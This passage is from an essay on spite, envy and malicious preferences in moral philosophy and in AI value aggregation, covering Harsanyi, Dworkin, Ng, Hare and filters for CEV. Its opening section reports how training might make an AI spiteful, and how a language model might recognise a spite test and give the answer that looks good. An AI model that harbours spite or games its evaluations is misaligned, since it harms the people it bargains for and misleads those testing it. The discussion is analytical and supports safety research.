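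### How training could make an AI spiteful

In a simulated bargain, an AI would have to work out what people want and perhaps bargain on their behalf. If the AI were spiteful, or mistakenly thought the people were, it might bargain for harm that none of them wanted. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. One is that spite can work as a commitment device, as described earlier.

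Competition is another possible source of spite. Suppose developers train three AI agents together and keep only the one with the highest score. Each has 10 points, and one gives up a point to remove three from each of the others. It finishes with 9 points to their 7, so the developers keep it. If they had compared its score with a fixed standard, it would have done better by leaving the others alone. An agent trained in many such contests might come to want others to lose, even outside a contest.

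An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how much their interests conflict, which could teach an AI to treat every gain for the other side as a loss.

An AI that learned from these experiments could easily misread people's motives. In the game where each player could disable the other, 78% of people did so. An AI that saw only those games might conclude that most people are spiteful, although nobody attacked when they were safe. In a division, a delegate that similarly mistook Ben's envy for spite would demand more than half for him.

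Finally, an AI might become spiteful by applying a lesson from training too widely. Suppose a group of agents learns to cooperate because each threatens to punish any cheater forever. If the threat works, nobody cheats and nobody carries it out, so training never reveals that the punishment is excessive. A simple desire to harm cheaters may also be easier to learn than how to judge what would deter them. The agents could then do great harm the first time someone cheats, perhaps by mistake.

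To reduce these risks, Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, replacing some contests in which one side must lose, and filtering spiteful examples out of the human data. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalize it. The researchers are not confident that this would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong in other ways. Success would depend partly on whether motives formed early in training persist, which is poorly understood.

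Testing an AI for spite is difficult because developers may sometimes want it to punish cheating. One-sided destruction games are a possible test. If an AI pays to harm a player who cannot hurt it, has done nothing wrong and will never learn what happened, it can't be defending itself or deterring anyone. But a language model may have read about these games and know which answer looks good. It may also not value the money, in which case paying would not show how much it would sacrifice to do harm.

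## The welfarist case for leaving antisocial preferences out

Few people seem willing to harm a stranger for no reason, but many will pay to make someone who is ahead of them worse off. A designer might want to ignore both kinds of preference. Ignoring them is awkward for anyone who accepts welfarism, the view that only individuals' welfare matters in judging outcomes. If people are better off when they get what they want, and everyone's welfare counts, then a sadist's satisfaction seems to count too.

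Suppose that an hour of torture would reduce Cora's welfare by 10,000 points, and that each mild sadist who watched it would gain one point, about as much as other people get from a good television programme. With a million viewers, total welfare would rise by 990,000 points, so a utilitarian would have to approve of the broadcast. A large enough audience would outweigh even worse torture. A bargain that gave Cora a veto would spare her the torture, but the viewers' ill will could still reduce her share of resources.

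### Harsanyi's answer

John Harsanyi addressed the problem in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He defended the view that the best society is the one with the highest average utility. In one of his arguments, he imagines someone who must choose between societies and has an equal chance of being anyone in the chosen society, with that person's tastes. He argues that a rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average utility.

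His other argument assumes that moral judgements about risky choices should be as consistent as a rational person's own. It also assumes that if someone prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* why these assumptions lead to adding up utilities. Suppose Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry. They could toss a coin to decide whether both or neither get their fruit, or they could toss it to decide which one does. Each has a 50% chance either way, so the two gambles are equally good for both of them and therefore equally good overall. So satisfying both must be worth as much as satisfying Ann alone plus satisfying Bob alone.

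Harsanyi measures utility by preferences because he thinks a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He corrects these wants for mistakes by asking what the person would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This is close to the extrapolation in CEV and has the same limitation, since a sadist who meets these conditions may still want others to suffer.

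He therefore goes further and excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences", naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarians' commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill toward Ben could not oblige anyone to help him hurt Cora out of malice. Ben still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". The hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered when society decides what counts as its good.

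### Whether goodwill supports the exclusion

Harsanyi's equal-chance argument, however, supports the broadcast, because a rational chooser with an equal chance of being Cora or any of the million viewers would expect to gain about 0.99 points from it. To avoid this result, Harsanyi has to remove the viewers' taste for cruelty before the chooser imagines being one of them, and nothing in the thought experiment justifies doing so. Excluding that taste also means that his other argument no longer applies to everything people prefer.

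The case therefore depends on goodwill. But goodwill toward Ben usually means wanting things to go well for him, even when that is bad for someone else. If he wants to build a house where Cora has her observatory, a utilitarian counts his wish and weighs it against hers. Harm to Cora can't be the whole reason for giving his malice no weight, because the house would harm her too and his wish to build it still counts.

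A defender could say that hurting Cora does Ben no good. This would be a claim about welfare, but it fits badly with Harsanyi's view that people's own wants determine what is good for them. Or the defender could accept that it does Ben some good but say that society should ignore such benefits. That gives up welfarism, because it makes the source of a person's welfare matter as well as the amount.

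The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams make a similar criticism in their introduction to the volume. They think Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences comes from a simple moral conviction that no formal test could capture. For example, a rule against preferences that refer negatively to other preferences would also exclude many ordinary moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They also see a mathematical difficulty, because Harsanyi derives each person's utility scale from all of their choices together, and what remains after removing malice may not fit a consistent scale.

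Harsanyi knew his account was incomplete. He mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for telling them apart.

His argument is more persuasive as an appeal to reciprocity. Ben wants other people to care about his wishes, but one of his wishes is for Cora to suffer. They could reasonably refuse to extend their goodwill to that wish, because it denies goodwill to Cora. But I would call this a principle of fairness, and someone who believes that all satisfaction counts has no obvious reason to accept it.

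### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes how he distinguishes personal preferences, which concern what a person gets, from external preferences, which concern what others get. A white applicant's preference for a segregated law school is personal if he holds it because segregation improves his chances of admission, and external if he holds it because he despises black people. Dworkin would ignore external preferences because, he says, counting them is a form of double counting.

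Suppose Ana and Cora both want the last free hour on a telescope, and it is worth one point to each. Ten bystanders have no use for the telescope but like Ana, and each would gain 0.1 points if she got the hour. If their preferences count, Ana's claim is worth two points and Cora's is worth one. Dworkin objects that Cora loses because she is less popular, and that this is incompatible with treating her as an equal.

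The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the bystanders would be undercounting, since part of what they care about would have no influence. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, because it works only if there is some other reason not to count external preferences. Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" to summarize his argument, not to make it.

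Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarianism rests on giving everyone's preferences equal weight, so Dworkin thinks it can't be neutral about a political theory that denies this. Chang replies that a utilitarian can consistently think the Nazi is wrong and still count his satisfaction, although the utilitarian would then be in the odd position of carrying out policies based on theories he rejects. Dworkin's argument would also exclude the political preferences of egalitarians who aren't utilitarians, and it wouldn't exclude the preferences of the viewers of Cora's torture, who may have no political theory and simply enjoy watching.

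Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a more precise version of the argument. Person 1 cares only about their own welfare, while person 2 also cares about person 1's, at half the weight of their own. In the first outcome, person 1 has 2 points of welfare and person 2 has 7. In the second, person 1 has 6 and person 2 has 2. Total welfare is higher in the first outcome, by 9 to 8. But if person 2's concern also counts, the second outcome has the higher total, by 11 to 10, because person 1's welfare is counted one and a half times.

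When people are spiteful, the same sum gives their victim's welfare too little weight. If Ben loses half a point of utility for every point Cora gains, her welfare counts only half as much as anyone else's. If 50 people each lose a tenth of a point, they lose five points together for every point she gains, so the total falls by four. A utilitarian AI that counted these preferences would try to make her worse off.

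Ng excludes concern for others that goes beyond its effect on a person's own happiness. A mother's grief for her child still counts, because it is suffering like any other. To show that the excluded kind of concern exists, Ng imagines a devil who offers you a choice between perfect bliss while everyone else goes to hell and very slightly less bliss while everyone else lives pleasantly. You would forget the choice at once, so you could feel neither guilt nor pride. Ng thinks most people would still save the others.

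The same distinction applies to malice. Ng's account would give no weight to a wish for Cora to suffer but would count the pleasure of watching her suffer, so it would still allow the broadcast.

The double-counting objection also applies to altruistic preferences. According to Ng, Harsanyi later suggested excluding all external preferences, including kind ones. That removes the contrast between goodwill and malice on which his earlier argument relied. It could also leave some victims unprotected, because concern for another individual is double counting only if that individual already counts. In a bargain where animals had no delegates, only people's concern would protect them. The hope expressed on Arbital that a few strong objectors could prevent cruelty to animals depends on such concern.

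Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, uses a different argument to reach a similar exclusion. Mori assumes that when a choice affects only one person's prospects, society should follow that person's preferences. Given some further assumptions about risk, society must then maximize a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and their feelings about others can influence only the weights.

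The theorem applies to the simple formula for spite but not to envy. Mori assumes that people don't care how their own outcome is correlated with other people's, whereas an envious person cares whether others do well when he does badly. Mori also proposes setting the weights by taking the geometric mean of the weights that individuals give one another. This requires everyone to care at least a little about everyone else, so it doesn't work if anyone is spiteful, and Mori acknowledges that prejudice would affect the weights. If half the population gave Cora only a hundredth of the weight they gave other people, and the rest treated her equally, her weight in the social objective would be a tenth of anyone else's.

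### Whether satisfied malice benefits anyone

A welfarist could exclude malicious preferences without abandoning welfarism if satisfying them did not benefit the person who holds them. One argument for this is that only some of a person's preferences bear on their welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates "welfare preferences", which concern a person's own welfare, from preferences about what would be best overall.

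The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason for some such limit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, you meet a stranger with a serious illness and strongly hope she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear about it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life better. Similarly, if Cora's telescopes break and Ben never finds out, it is hard to see how this would be good for him, even if he always wanted it.

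In a later essay, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi makes the related argument that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not their own. If a wish for someone else's good isn't a wish for one's own good, presumably a wish for someone else's harm isn't either. Harsanyi doesn't draw this conclusion, because he doesn't limit utility to self-regarding preferences in that essay.

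But Cora's viewers do find out, and they enjoy themselves. In the same essay, Harsanyi observes that sports fans enjoy a victory because they already wanted their team to win. If this pleasure is good for the fans, it is hard to explain why the viewers' pleasure isn't good for the viewers. Some philosophers would say that pleasure in cruelty has no value for the person who feels it, or is even bad for them. On that view, no number of viewers could justify the broadcast.

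This would solve the puzzle, but it relies on a disputed theory of welfare that the viewers would probably reject. An AI that acted on it would overrule people about what is good for them, and the same reasoning might lead it to discount other pleasures that its designers thought worthless.

### Counting every preference

Other utilitarians accept that malicious satisfaction counts, but reject cruelty because of its consequences. J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant delights in the false belief that others are being tortured, and he thought it better than a universe with nobody in it. According to Smart, people find sadism repugnant because sadists do harm in the real world.

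In an essay in the same volume as Harsanyi's, R. M. Hare gives three reasons why a utilitarian would hardly ever let a sadist have his way. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find other pleasures or be cured, and allowing cruelty has terrible side effects. Hare accepts that a Nazi's wishes ought to prevail if they were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering they caused, but he thinks no actual Nazi had wishes that strong. He thinks critics who invent such cases are testing the theory with moral intuitions that people developed for ordinary life.

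Chang answers that the Nazis' wishes need not be unusually strong if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. Harsanyi made the same point against Hare in 1988. The numbers don't have to be unrealistic either. In representative samples, about 4% of adults destroyed a stranger's money when deciding alone. If that rate held worldwide, more than 200 million adults would do the same. If only one in 1,000 of them would enjoy watching Cora's torture, that would be more than 200,000 people, and only 10,000 viewers are needed to justify it.

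Hare's defence is also less reassuring when an AI makes the decision. He wants ordinary people to follow simple moral rules because they lack time and information and tend to favour themselves. He contrasts them with an imaginary archangel who knows all the facts and can work out what is best in each case. A superintelligent AI would be more like the archangel. It might be able to prevent the side effects that usually make cruelty a bad policy, and then it would have no utilitarian reason to follow the simple rule against cruelty. On the other hand, it could give sadists a convincing imitation of a victim who felt nothing. This would satisfy those who wanted the pleasure of watching, but not those who wanted someone to suffer.

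The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell also oppose excluding preferences. Chang reports that they expect the sadist's gain to be smaller than everyone else's loss, and that they suggest refusing to satisfy harmful preferences might change those preferences over time. Chang objects that genocide would be wrong even if its supporters could never change.

The positions differ most over malice that people enjoy and malice that they never learn has succeeded:

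| Position | Pleasure in another's pain | Wish for harm, if the person never learns of it | Altruistic wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's 1977 essay | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Dworkin | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ng | Counted | Excluded | Only the feelings count |
| Hare | Counted | Counted | Counted |

### When everyone prefers the excluded outcome

Kaplow and Shavell object mainly that excluding preferences can make everyone worse off by their own standards. They claim that any rule that depends on something besides people's utilities will sometimes violate the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

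An example of Sen's shows how this can happen. In one outcome, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person has the same utility in both outcomes. A welfarist has to call them equally good, but anyone who discounts sadistic pleasure will prefer the tax. Now suppose each person also gets a tiny benefit in the torture outcome. Both people then prefer that outcome, but a rule that favoured the tax by more than a tiny margin would still rank the tax higher.

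Chang would avoid the conflict by following unanimous preferences and using principles of fairness only when people disagree. The disadvantage is that a trivial benefit to everyone could suddenly reverse society's judgement about torture.

In simple models of spite, the conflict is rarer than it sounds. Suppose Ben minds each unit Cora gets, and Cora is selfish. Cora agrees only to changes that give her more, and Ben agrees to those only if he gets enough more to make up for her gain. Any change they both want therefore increases both their shares, so a rule that ignored Ben's spite would approve it too. The same is true if both are spiteful, provided that the product of their spite weights is less than one.

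Above that threshold, unanimous preferences can be destructive. If Ben and Cora each have a weight of 2 and get 50 units, each has a utility of 50 − 100 = −50. Both would be happier if someone burned the whole stock. An AI that excluded their spite would give them 50 units each against their unanimous wishes. This violates the Pareto principle, but I doubt many people would count that against the AI, since burning the stock would leave both with nothing, and each would benefit only from the other's loss.

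Excluding altruism can cause the conflict much more easily. In the earlier case, the whole stock would keep Ben alive for 1,000 years or Cora for 3,000. With altruism excluded, the Nash solution gives each of them half the stock, so he gets 500 years and she gets 1,500. Suppose Ben values each of Cora's years half as much as one of his own. If he gave her another 1% of the stock, he would lose 10 years and she would gain 30, which he values as much as 15 of his own. Both of them want this transfer, but a rule based only on each person's own years would keep the equal split.

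Mori's weighting rule also violates a form of the Pareto principle, but Mori cites a result by Eden and Piacquadio (2026) that shows a drawback of keeping it. In their model, if society always favours what is better according to everyone's full preferences, people's feelings about one another almost entirely determine society's choices.

Spite can also concern one particular thing rather than a person's overall welfare. In another of Sen's examples, a prude would rather read a scandalous novel himself than let someone else enjoy it. The other person would love to read it but would enjoy seeing the prude read it even more. If each person decides what they themselves read, the prude leaves the book alone and the other person reads it, although both would have preferred that only the prude read it.

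Chang suggests that people should be able to trade away their rights in such cases. Cederborg would let a hostile preference count if its target agreed. Cora could then accept payment to give up something Ben hated her having, but nobody could use his hatred against her without her consent.

The Pareto principle is less of an obstacle to leaving out antisocial preferences if it is stated in terms of what is good for people, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it, and not what they prefer. If satisfying Ben's malice does him no good, then ignoring it can't make him worse off in the relevant sense. But whether it does him good depends on what welfare is, which is disputed.

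### Envy and the desire for status

Harsanyi lists envy alongside sadism, but an envious person may have suffered a real loss. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls calls envy excusable when a person's lower position damages their self-respect so badly that nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. Rawls considers self-respect one of the most important things a society can provide. A designer who agreed could count the damage to Ben's self-respect without counting his wish to see Cora made worse off.

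Hare also treats the misery of envy as a harm of inequality, and as one reason utilitarians should favour a fairly equal distribution. That misery would also matter on Ng's account. But if the AI gave people resources to relieve their envy, those who suffered from it most would get the most.

Envy is also hard to separate from a desire for status, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed in *Human Compatible* (2019). Write w₁ for Ben's own welfare, leaving aside his feelings about Cora, and w₂ for hers. Russell's formula adds how much Ben cares about her (k), how much he envies her (e) and how much pride he takes in doing better than her (p):

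u = w₁ + k × w₂ − e × (w₂ − w₁) + p × (w₁ − w₂)

Collecting the terms gives

u = (1 + e + p) × w₁ + (k − e − p) × w₂

Envy and pride therefore act like a negative weight on Cora's welfare, just as sadism does. If Ben is otherwise indifferent to her, and e and p are both 0.5, his utility is 2w₁ − w₂, so he would make the same choices as someone with a spite weight of 0.5. An AI that deleted every negative weight on other people's welfare would also delete the ordinary wish to win a race or be the best in one's field.

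Deleting the weight would also leave Ben with a utility of 2w₁, so in a simple sum his welfare would count twice as much as that of someone who had never been envious. This is an example of the scaling difficulty that Sen and Williams raised. The Nash solution avoids it because it doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility.

Choices can partly distinguish a desire for status from spite. In Russell's formula, envy and pride alone cannot produce a spite weight of 1 or more, so a person who would give up a whole unit to destroy one of Cora's must want something else. For weaker preferences, it would help to know how Ben would feel if Cora fell behind him but Ana took her place. His rank would not change, so he would gain nothing if he cared only about status, but he would still be pleased if he hated Cora. An AI that could examine his motives directly might not need such tests.

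### Envy and complaints of injustice

According to Rawls, people who resent having less, rather than merely envy those with more, must think that unjust institutions or someone's wrongdoing caused the difference. They should be prepared to explain why they think so.

Suppose Ben objects to the equal split that gives him 500 years and Cora 1,500, and demands three quarters of the stock so that they can live equally long. He may be envious, or he may believe that justice requires equal lives. One test is whether he would accept a quarter of the stock if he were the one who needed less. If so, he is applying a principle, but if he would insist on half, he probably just dislikes being behind.

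The test reveals Ben's motive, but not whether he is right. He could be envious and still have a valid complaint, or be sincere but mistaken. The two workers in Birkeland and Tungodden's example might both pass, since each could sincerely believe in a standard that happened to give him more than half. An AI that excluded envy but counted every sincere complaint still could not satisfy both, so it would also need a theory of justice to decide between them.

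Harsanyi would exclude resentment too, which could seem to dismiss the claims of people who have suffered injustice. If Ben had imprisoned Cora, she might want her freedom, compensation and the satisfaction of seeing him suffer. Only the last is a wish for Ben to lose out for its own sake, so an AI could exclude it and still recognize her other claims. But many people think that punishing wrongdoers is part of justice, and Macé and colleagues describe the wish to punish them as ubiquitous. Excluding that wish would overrule a large part of humanity, far more people than excluding sadism would.

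## Removing spite and envy before the bargain begins

Suppose the designers leave Ben's spite out of the bargain. This is easy in the two-person model, because his spite is a single term in the formula u = b − s × c. Without that term, his utility is his own share, and the Nash solution splits the stock equally. The table shows the effect on Ben when he and Cora divide 100 units. It measures his gain over disagreement by his actual values, including spite.

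| Ben's spite weight | Share if his spite counts | Gain | Share if the AI deletes it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 83 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

At s = 1, Ben's share falls from 75 to 50. By his unfiltered values, Cora's 50 units cancel out his own, so he gains nothing over disagreement. At s = 2, he would prefer disagreement. If the procedure also required his consent under those unfiltered values, he would hold out for at least 67 units, and his spite would again affect the outcome. The AI therefore has to be willing to proceed without that consent.

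Removing envy changes nothing when a unit is worth the same to everyone, but it can matter a lot otherwise. When Cora could live three times as long as Ben on the same stock, Ben got three quarters of it if he was envious with α = 1. With his envy removed, he gets half, so he lives for 500 years and she lives for 1,500. By his original, envious preferences, the 1,000-year gap outweighs his 500 years of life, so he would prefer no deal.

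A filter does the most good for the least sacrifice when many people mildly dislike the same person. In the group of 100 where 50 people each minded Cora's gains a tenth as much as their own losses, she got a sixth of a unit. Deleting their dislike raises her share to one unit and takes less than 2% of each of those 50 people's resources. Even judged by their unfiltered values, they keep nine tenths of what they had gained from the deal.

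### Extrapolation as a filter

If Ben would lose his spite on reflection, nobody has to overrule him. He would value his 50 units at 50 and have no complaint about Cora's. CEV relies on this kind of change.

In Arbital's examples, arguments might persuade someone to stop wanting revenge on the Capulets, and self-knowledge might lead a campaigner to stop wanting to outlaw green shoes. The campaigner believes they want the ban out of simple goodness of heart. A printout of their emotions would reveal a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change their mind.

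Yudkowsky adds a first step in which the AI checks whether a person wants a particular desire to be part of his volition, and leaves it out if he doesn't. Someone who feels hatred but wishes he didn't can therefore have it excluded.

Like Fred, the Capulets' enemy and the campaigner already hold some value by which their own hostility is wrong. But someone else might think that the Capulets deserve to suffer and that a civilization that spares them is not worth preserving.

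Reflection could even make some people crueller. Arbital acknowledges that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A believer might pity heretics but see his pity as a weakness. If he became more like the person he wished to be, he would lose the pity that protected them.

A short essay called *CEV* argues that people differ more about distant, abstract matters than about what is close at hand. If so, extrapolating people toward their ideals would make agreement harder, so the essay suggests finding humanity's common will first and extrapolating afterwards. That order would keep the believer's pity, but it would also bring today's grudges into the bargain before anyone could outgrow them.

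The experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence about whether thinking makes people less vengeful. The review cited by Macé and colleagues suggests that people take revenge without consciously considering deterrence. If so, learning that revenge deters nobody would not remove their reason for wanting it. A long talk about civilizations would have to change their minds some other way, perhaps by drawing attention to harm they cared about more.

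Practice alone does not seem to help, since experience did not make ultimatum players more willing to accept low offers or make auction bidders less harmful. Being around other people could reduce spite or increase it. Having to discuss their reasons made groups less destructive, but the Slovak adolescents readily copied their peers' hostility when the victim was Roma.

This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people as if they had "grown up farther together", and the result could depend on whom they grew up with. He also imagines the AI predicting what someone would think after another fifty years of growing up. None of these experiments lasted that long, so they can't show how much hatred would remain.

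As another partial safeguard, Yudkowsky's original proposal required less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. A fanatic who wants the AI to punish heretics is asking it to act, and the heretics are asking it not to, so the heretics have the advantage. Envy is harder to stop this way, because "don't let Cora get ahead of me" is also a request to prevent something. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting design, since they could make the design too hard to improve.

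### A vote by the people who built the AI

Arbital also considers what to do if reflection fails on a huge scale. Suppose that 90% of people, after thinking everything through, would happily allow the creation of artificial people as slaves, as long as they themselves belonged to the class of owners. They would enjoy this so much that the other 10% could not outbid them in a moral parliament. The outline suggests a check in four stages:

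1. The AI works out the extrapolated volition of everyone on Earth.
2. It does the same for the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. This second volition votes yes or no on the first.
3. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes or welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition votes on the new result. If the answer is still no, the AI shuts down safely.

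The AI also has to delete some strategic thoughts. If the extrapolated people worried about the vote, they might adjust their wishes to pass it, and the contributors would then influence the result without casting a vote. To prevent this, the AI extrapolates everyone as if they were not worried about the vote. It also deletes any thought the contributors have that the fallback would suit them better, so that they reject the first result only if they find it too horrible to allow.

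The third stage is meant to leave its victims without a reasonable complaint. If acting without regard for others is acceptable, the contributors may disregard the parts of people that would act that way. This is a good answer to someone who simply wants to rule, but it is less effective against a sincere fanatic who would accept the punishment he wants for heretics if he became one himself.

The test would remove more than spite, and it may also miss some spite and envy. It would catch a sadist, but also a selfish person who bears nobody ill will and would just stop thinking about others once he no longer needed them. If absolute power would corrupt most people in this way, the AI might have to discard a large part of humanity's wishes. An envious ruler, however, might look after everyone's welfare and only make sure that nobody overtook him. It is unclear whether the test would remove his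 envy, or the hatred of someone who would care for everyone except one family.

Milder effects of spite would probably never reach the third stage. A contributor who saw Cora get 25 units and Ben get 75 might think this unfair, but would hardly call it too horrible to allow. The check could stop the punishment of the heretics if the contributors were not fanatics themselves. If the project's main funder hated heretics, even on reflection, the vote would not protect them.

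Checking the result also tempts the checkers to change it. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build such an AI, look at the future it has planned, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Letting the contributors' extrapolated selves vote reduces this danger, because those selves may have outgrown such ideas. Arbital also suggests having one volunteer look at the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that no other information gets out.

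In 2004, Yudkowsky was reluctant to give programmers more than a veto over CEV. He thought they would be taking over the world if they adjusted it while it was running, but that they could always refuse to run it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would have allowed them about three attempts at choosing whose wishes to extrapolate. By his distinction, the votes are off switches, but rerunning the procedure without the parts of people that failed a test looks more like steering.

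### Giving people a say over wishes about them

Cederborg's filter, from *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, protects each person whose wishes the AI extrapolates. The AI takes a preference about that person into account only if it counts as concern for their well-being, or if they would approve of the AI doing so.

Removing spite before the bargain works well against the fanatics in the original thought experiment. Their wish to punish Steve is not concern for his well-being, and he would not approve of it, so the AI ignores it. Their delegates can no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics have no reason to accept a lesser one to avoid it. The imagined lottery can stay, so a 51% majority still has to bargain with everyone else.

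The rule might not exclude a different sort of fanatic. An inquisitor may want to torture Steve because he sincerely believes it will save Steve's soul, and he would call this concern for Steve's well-being. If he is wrong about the afterlife, knowing the facts would change his mind. But he might think that holding the right faith is part of living well, even if it has no further consequences, and then the AI would have to decide what well-being is. The AI could always require the approval of the person affected, but then it would also ignore a parent's wish that a sick child take medicine the child doesn't want.

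The rule has another gap, because it covers only people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Suppose a sadist wants to create new minds and torment them. Those minds are not in the group, so the rule does not exclude his wish. Anyone who cares about their suffering would have a reason to make concessions to him, as the heretics did to the fanatics. If he wanted to create the minds only to upset Steve, the AI could ignore his wish because it would be about Steve. But a sadist who enjoyed their pain for its own sake would keep his bargaining power unless the designers extended the rule to possible future minds.

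Suppose Ben is Cora's envious neighbour, who wants her to live no longer than he does. The AI ignores this wish, and she gets her 1,500 years. But Ana might believe, without any envy, that justice requires everyone to live equally long. Her belief is also partly about Cora, who would lose by it and might not approve. If the AI ignored every such belief, it would discard many ordinary views about justice along with Ben's envy. It could count Ana's belief because it shows concern for Ben, but then Ben could argue that his own wish also shows concern for him.

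The rule is hardest to accept when the target has done something wrong. If Ben has imprisoned Cora and she wants him to suffer for it, the AI counts her wish only if he would approve. He might approve if he felt remorse and thought he deserved it, especially after reflection, but he would refuse if he were unrepentant. The rule would therefore give the most protection from victims' anger to the people who felt least sorry for their crimes. Cora could still ask for her freedom, because that wish is about herself.

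The rule also does not stop people from harming Steve out of indifference. If a majority wanted his land for a reservoir and didn't care what became of him, they could say their preference was about land. Cederborg considers giving people influence over preferences about them necessary for an acceptable AI, but not sufficient.

### Excluding people instead of preferences

A cruder method is to exclude spiteful people from the procedure. This is tempting if they are as rare as Yudkowsky's spoilants, since few people would object to excluding 1% of the delegates if that 1% wants to create Hell.

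But Ben's spite is only one of his wishes. If the AI excludes him, it also ignores his wish for a comfortable life, and he gets nothing unless somebody else cares what happens to him. Excluding the 50 people who mildly dislike Cora would leave them with nothing and give everyone else two units instead of one. Deleting only their dislike would protect her just as well and take almost nothing from them. Exclusion would also give everyone a reason to find malice in others, because those who remain get more each time the AI excludes someone.

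Excluding everyone who wants revenge might leave hardly anyone in the bargain, because the wish to punish wrongdoing is so common. Excluding only would-be torturers would remove far fewer people, but the AI would have to examine everyone's extrapolated wishes to find them. Once it could do that, it could usually remove the wish to torture and keep the person in the bargain. Exclusion would be useful mainly when the AI could not separate a person's hatred from their other wishes.

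The designers could instead choose a small group of admirable people, such as Nobel Prize winners, and extrapolate only their preferences. But skill at physics is weak evidence of kindness, and one bitter rivalry would have more influence in a group of a few hundred than among billions.

Arbital's main reasons for including everyone are fairness and political support. "Everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without a long argument. It includes young children and members of remote tribes who have never heard of AI, because they will have to live in the future the AI creates and because ignoring powerless people seems especially unfair. Once the designers make exceptions, every group has to worry that it will be excluded next.

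Yudkowsky tests such decisions by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them to extrapolate all of humanity, and he thinks they would advise him to do the same. If each side excluded the people it considered malicious, both would have a strong reason to fight over who builds the AI first.

Including everyone does not guarantee support either. One commenter on Arbital's outline points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter suggests that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. The designers could then safely exclude a spiteful person who has no power, but they would have to make concessions to a powerful one, whose hatred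 is much more dangerous.

### Spite in disguise

All of these filters except excluding whole people depend on recognizing spite, which often looks like something else. Fred said he wanted to kill Steve because Steve hurt people, and the campaigner gave moral reasons for banning green shoes. An AI that could examine their minds might check whether they would still want the same thing if they hated no one. But finding hatred behind an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Steve may really hurt people, and someone who hated him might notice first.

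Spite can also look exactly like an ordinary claim to resources. Suppose Ben is selfish, but a deal would require him to use 50 units to move his village. His gain from the deal is b − 50, where b is now his share out of 100, and the Nash solution gives him 75 units. A spiteful Ben with s = 1 also gets 75, because his utility in a division between two people is b − (100 − b), which is twice the selfish Ben's gain. The two Bens would rank every division the same way and accept the same gambles, so an AI that knew only those choices could not tell which of them deserved the extra units.

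To tell whether Ben is spiteful or has to move his village, the AI would have to consider outcomes other than simple divisions of the units. If a fire destroyed ten of Cora's units and none of Ben's, he would be pleased if he were spiteful and would not care if he had to move his village. The AI could ask a similar question about a neighbour who wants to surround Cora's observatory with bright lights. If he would still want the lights after she moved away, he probably just likes them.

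These tests are harder to apply if the AI must rely on what people tell it. If the AI counts spite, a selfish Ben can gain 25 units by convincing it that his spite weight is 1. A filter removes that incentive but gives a spiteful Ben a reason to invent a village. He might also come to care sincerely about something that would ruin Cora's plans. Even an AI that could read his mind would then find a real preference with no ill will.

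People can also use their reports to hurt others directly. In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, for example, the telecommunications group Cellcom had to pay 30% more than its rival Pelephone for a worse set of frequencies. Its chief executive explained on Twitter, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us." As in the student auctions described earlier, a losing bidder can often raise the winner's price at no cost to itself.

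Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, looked for auction rules that would stop losing bidders from raising the winner's price out of spite. They assumed a very weak form of spite, in which bidders hurt others only when it costs them nothing. The rules also had to ensure that bidders had no reason to lie and never lost money by bidding honestly. When one item is for sale, the only rules that work offer it to the bidders in a fixed order, each at a price set in advance, until somebody accepts. Under these rules, nobody's bid affects anyone else's price.

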